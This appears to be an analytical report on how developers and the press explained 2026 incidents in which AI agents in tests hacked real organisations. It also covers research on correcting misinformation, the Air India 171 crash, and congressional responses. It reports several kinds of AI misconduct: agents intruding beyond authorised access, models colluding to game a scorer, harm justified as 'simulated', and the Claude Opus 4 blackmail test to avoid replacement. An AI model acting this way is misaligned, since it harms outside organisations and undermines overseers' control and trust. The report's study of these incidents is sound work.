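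Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did serious harm in about a third of their runs in the simulated hacking exercise. In every harmful run, the model had written that its surroundings were simulated.

The models were right that they were in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. They may do harm only when they have good reason to think that nobody real will suffer. Or "this is simulated" may be an excuse, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5 on the real internet. A test can't distinguish between these explanations if the models recognise that it is simulated. Even the first explanation is not very reassuring, because a model willing to attack anything it considers fake could do real damage when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

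### Misconfigured environment or misaligned model

Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" (the most immediate cause) of its incidents and says the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. Both claims are well supported. If the environments had been isolated as intended, no outside organisation would have been harmed. But an open connection rarely led to a break-in. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in only six of the 141,006 runs that may have had internet access.

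AISI's test also points to the models as a cause. Every agent had internet access, but Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs, while five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. The environment was similar for all of them, so it can't explain the difference.

"Misconfigured environment" fits OpenAI's case less well than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's models used connections that someone had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier. In its shorter August post, OpenAI called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

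The models behaved harmfully, and their environment let the harm reach outsiders. A developer has to fix both problems, but the behaviour matters more for the future, because a model will eventually run in many environments its developer doesn't control. OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for both, since they trained the models and chose the conditions in which to run them.

### The evidence each kind of claim needs

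| Claim | Evidence needed | Still missing for the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is linked to the behaviour | How often the behaviour occurs with and without it | The number of agents with unsolved tasks that never joined the board |
| The condition contributed | Repeated runs that change only that condition | Runs of the research model with solvable tasks, or with a way to give up |
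| It was necessary | Evidence that no other route led to the same result | For the boundary, very little |
| It was sufficient | The same result whenever the condition is present, whatever else changes | No proposed cause comes close |
| Training created the tendency | Two versions of a model whose training differs in one respect | A version of OpenAI's model trained without rewarded cheating |
| A safeguard would have prevented it | A replay with the safeguard fixed in advance, including false alarms and the staff's response | The test method and the false alarm rate |
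| The model had a certain motive | Situations in which different motives would lead to different actions | Runs in which agents can get either the solutions or details of the scorer, but not both |

Several of these experiments require the research model, which OpenAI has kept in restricted storage.

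## How early accounts shape public belief and policy

Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of its incidents. OpenAI still attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a motive that its outside investigators no longer consider the main one. Many people read the July statements and nothing after them. Even those who read the later versions may have changed their minds less than one would expect because of what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which an explanation people have used to make sense of an event keeps shaping their thinking after they learn it was wrong.

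### The warehouse fire experiments

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that oil paint and gas cylinders had been carelessly stored in a closet, then read a correction saying the closet had been empty. When later asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still blamed the paint and gas. An immediate correction worked no better than a later one.

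*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports averages per reader for an experiment of this kind with 81 students.

| What readers learned | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
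| The same, then that the closet was empty and there were signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Readers who never heard about the paint and gas still scored 2.10, probably because answers about carelessness counted too. If that score is the baseline, the bare denial removed about 8% of the misinformation's effect, and the denial with a new cause removed about 77%. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, since 95% of the readers who got the bare denial remembered it. But even readers who got the new cause still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as those who had never seen a correction.

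Johnson and Seifert think people hold on to the old cause because the story stops making sense without it. If the closet was empty, readers can't explain what exploded. When they are told about arson, they have another explanation and can let go of the paint. Another of their experiments, with 61 students, supports this. When the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, 80% of readers remembered them, but hardly anyone used them to explain the fire.

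In that experiment, only 13% of all readers named the paint and gas when the researchers asked directly for the cause. But about 65% referred to the paint and gas somewhere in their answers as if they had been there. A survey whose only question is what caused an event could therefore miss most of the influence of a bad first account.

The advantage of a new cause may be smaller than these results suggest. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the warehouse experiment online with 78 Americans. Both kinds of correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, and the data slightly favoured their being equally effective. But the two corrected groups had only 21 and 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

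### How much corrections help

Later reviews are more encouraging about corrections in general. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found that little of the misinformation's influence remained after correction. The average was –0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed that influence entirely.

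Walter and Tukachinsky's review found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction was delayed. A developer's first statement about an incident usually meets all three conditions, because the developer has the records, the press repeats its words, and the correction takes weeks. The review also found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the misinformation, which is a good reason for developers to correct their own statements instead of leaving it to outsiders.

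Most of these experiments use invented stories, and that flatters corrections. In Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, a review of 65 studies, corrections had a correlation of .48 with belief when researchers had made up the misinformation, and only .14 when it came from the real world. (Higher is better.)

Researchers also disagree about how to measure a correction's success. A correction can reduce people's belief in a false claim and still leave them believing it more than people who never heard it. Chan and Albarracin's 2023 review of science misinformation combined the two measures into one score, in which zero means that the correction's effect and the leftover influence are equal. The average was close to zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were mostly unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science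 misinformation*, objected that the combined score mixed two different things and hid a real benefit.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined score in their reply to that critique, but also report the correction effect separately, as a modest improvement of 0.39 standard deviations. They suspect that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail, so the true figure may be lower. Both sides accept that corrections reduce belief in false claims. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reaches much the same conclusion and adds that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong.

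When readers learn the source of an explanation also seems to matter. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a fictional news report about a waterworks shutdown, in which a journalist or a blogger gave an initial explanation that was later withdrawn. The journalist's explanation continued to influence readers more than the blogger's, but only when they learned the source before reading the explanation rather than after. The study tested the credibility of sources, not labels such as "preliminary", but its results suggest putting such a label above the explanation, where people will see it first.

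By these standards, Anthropic corrected its explanation well, though slowly. It withdrew the claim that its models had simply been mistaken about their surroundings and instead attributed their behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. Readers of OpenAI's account got less help, because the new explanation, that the motive was to fool the scorer, came only from METR and Redwood Research and not from OpenAI, which they had heard from first.

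### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that the effect on trust depended on how the uncertainty was expressed. In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range from minimum to maximum, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

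| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range barely lowered trust, and the small drop in trust in the number could be chance. The vague warning lowered trust much more. In a second experiment, the warning again lowered trust in the number but no longer lowered trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, and it had no effect on trust in the source.

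Those experiments end before participants find out whether the figure was right. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) studied what happens after people find out. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things the government didn't know yet. Everyone then learned that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

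The two groups trusted the official equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident announcement. The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% was outside its range. But in it the official had warned that the government might not know everything yet, and people were more forgiving when the estimate changed.

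These results support giving a percentage for an uncertain explanation, such as the "about 80% likely" in the rewritten version of OpenAI's July statement, but they don't prove that doing so would work. Nobody in these studies was reading about a company's own accident, and the cause of an accident isn't a quantity that can turn out somewhat higher or lower.

### Air India flight 171

An air crash is a harder test of these findings because people want an explanation much more. On 12 June 2025 Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad. It killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report on 12 July, within the 30 days that Annex 13 allows.

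Investigators had found that the engines' fuel switches moved to "CUTOFF" and both engines lost power. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) recounts that the engines did not recover in time. The AAIB's report also paraphrased an exchange from the cockpit recording in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The report did not identify the speakers or name a cause.

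Within a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that early American assessments pointed to the captain. The AAIB and the head of the NTSB both called such stories premature. The warehouse experiments suggest that people would have speculated anyway. The switches explain why the engines stopped, but the report left open why the switches moved, so readers who want a complete story have to supply a reason themselves. The paraphrased exchange gave them something to argue about without enough detail to settle the argument. The AAIB told India's Supreme Court that an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevents it from releasing the recording, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026).

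Investigators have made only limited findings public since then. On 29 July 2026 the government said they had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, which guards against accidental movement. IANS's headline, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026), is broader than that finding supports. A sound lock makes it less likely that someone knocked the switches by accident, but it doesn't rule out an electrical fault. Investigators were still examining the thrust control module. India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026) called the question in its title the biggest one still unanswered a year after the crash.

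An online summary of The Week's anniversary article attributed the preliminary report's switch finding to an interim report "released on the anniversary", so a reader could easily have mistaken an eleven-month-old finding for a new one.

The wait for a final report has also had consequences. An NGO, a law student and the father of one of the dead pilots asked the Supreme Court for an independent investigation under its supervision, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The government promised the court a draft by early October. Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash* reports that on 18 November the government asked for another two to three weeks, and that the petitioners questioned the repeated delays. By early December the AAIB had still not published a final report. In June it was still asking the press and public not to speculate, according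 to IANS's *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026).

The AAIB followed the aviation rules by separating the facts from the cause, but people still blamed the pilots. The separation still helped, because the AAIB named no cause that it might later have to retract. But 17 months is a long time to ask people not to speculate. A developer in a similar position could list the explanations that fit the facts and say what evidence would decide between them. It should also allow for an explanation nobody has thought of, since Hugging Face's two guesses about its attacker in July were both wrong.

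### Claude Opus 4's blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model often attempted blackmail. Testers asked it to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

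Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Neither headline mentions a test, and TechCrunch's sounds as if real engineers had tried to switch off a real system. Both articles then explained that the company was fictional, the emails were planted and the model lacked alternatives, but only people who read past the headline would have learned this.

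TechCrunch wrote that the model tries more ethical means before it turns to blackmail, which sounds as though both happened in the same test. According to the system card, the blackmail scenario offered no such means. This small error makes the model look as though it resorted to blackmail only after trying everything else.

The result still matters when the missing conditions are included. In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic found that models from several other companies also blackmailed people in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was in a test (7%), so the fact that it was a test is a poor reason to dismiss the finding. A better summary would have been that the model usually chose blackmail when its only alternative was to accept replacement.

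### The headlines of summer 2026

Most reporters covering the July incidents mentioned a test, although the involvement of real victims gave them less reason to. But they blurred the difference between a model that breaks through a barrier and one that uses an open connection. For example, the full headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) ends with "on their own", and the story calls the incidents "self-directed cyberattacks". Anthropic had written that Claude did not "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of them. The testers had told the models to attack something, and the internet connection was already open.

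Further down the article, ABC News quoted Anthropic's explanation, including its statement that "the models did what their evaluation asked", which gave careful readers a less alarming account than the headline did. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the idea that a mistaken belief had been the main cause, so that account turned out to be too reassuring. The headline was still unsupported when ABC News published it. But a reporter can represent a company's statement accurately and still pass on an explanation that is later withdrawn, so it helps to attribute the explanation to the company and say who has checked it.

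The Washington Post published *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) on 10 August, between OpenAI's Black Hat talk and its technical report. The story opened with the claim that OpenAI's staff "didn't notice for weeks" that models were colluding on how to cheat. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that an internal team had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, about two weeks after the messages began, and that nobody had escalated the matter. Someone who read only the earlier story would probably conclude that OpenAI needed better monitoring, but the later account suggests that it also needed people to act on what they had seen.

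Early accounts stated the motive confidently. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, wrote in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* that the models had broken in, "looking for the answers", and had read ExploitGym's "answer key". Hugging Face softened that description of its datasets on 30 July, and METR later concluded that most of the agents focused more on the scorer than on the answers.

How much of this the public remembers is unknown. No poll or experiment published by early December seems to have measured what people believe caused the July incidents, or whether the August and September reports changed their minds. Headlines are weak evidence of belief because they don't show what readers remembered.

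Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment in which everyone sees OpenAI's statement of 21 July, then some people get a bare correction and others get METR's alternative explanation. They should also ask indirect questions, such as how another developer could prevent a similar incident, because readers in the warehouse study rarely named the withdrawn cause when asked directly.

### The suspicion that disclosure is marketing

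Some people also doubted the disclosures because announcing that a model has hacked three organisations advertises its ability to hack. Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that it was hard "not to be cynical and think this is marketing". One of the firm's analysts thought Anthropic was comparing its talent with OpenAI's. The article also points out that, by Anthropic's account, the newest model was the one that stopped when it recognised a real target, which favours the company's latest product.

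That last criticism has held up fairly well, since two newer models still did serious harm in about a third of Anthropic's later simulation runs.

Marketing is a less convincing explanation for why the companies disclosed anything. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the event secret. DeepLearning.AI conceded that the incident "doubles as an advertisement" for OpenAI's models, but pointed out that both companies had confirmed it. Anthropic had more choice, because its models had broken into three organisations and the two it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Yet its statement was a poor advertisement for its models' hacking skill. Anthropic said that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities. The company also revealed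 that it had missed the break-ins for up to three months.

A disclosure can be both true and flattering. Outsiders can't determine a company's motives from the tone of its disclosures, but they can check whether it has published facts that hurt it and let someone else examine the records. By that standard, the August and September reports are much harder to dismiss as marketing than the July statements were.

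### Congress acts before the full reports

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example. OpenAI had identified its models two days earlier, and it published its technical report 34 days after the bill's introduction.

The incident didn't lead to the draft bill, although the order of events makes it look that way. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The incident may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill. It also gave them a vivid example, though an awkward one, because the bill's reporting duty excludes structured testing and might not have covered the incident.

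Citing an incident early is reasonable if the argument depends only on confirmed facts. By 23 July both companies had confirmed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and that fact is enough to argue that developers should be able to shut a model down. It was too early to base a law on any explanation of why the models had done it.

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, used the early accounts mainly to ask questions. He led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions or released the logs. For example, Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, or what it still did not know about each incident.

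The second letter shows how one company's disclosure can improve the questions asked of another. Because OpenAI had just reported that its staff saw warning signs in May, Casar asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone had been responsible for checking the network logs. Casar also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR finished its review.

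Some of Casar's criticism relied on an account from Anthropic that turned out to be incomplete. The letter cited that account in stating that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. But Casar had also asked which tests the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

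Casar was also sceptical of the claim that safeguards on released models would have prevented the behaviour, saying that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" it without the logs. Anthropic published the results of its own tests of those safeguards in September. The results gave Congress more information than the July assurance had, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's account of how it ran the tests.
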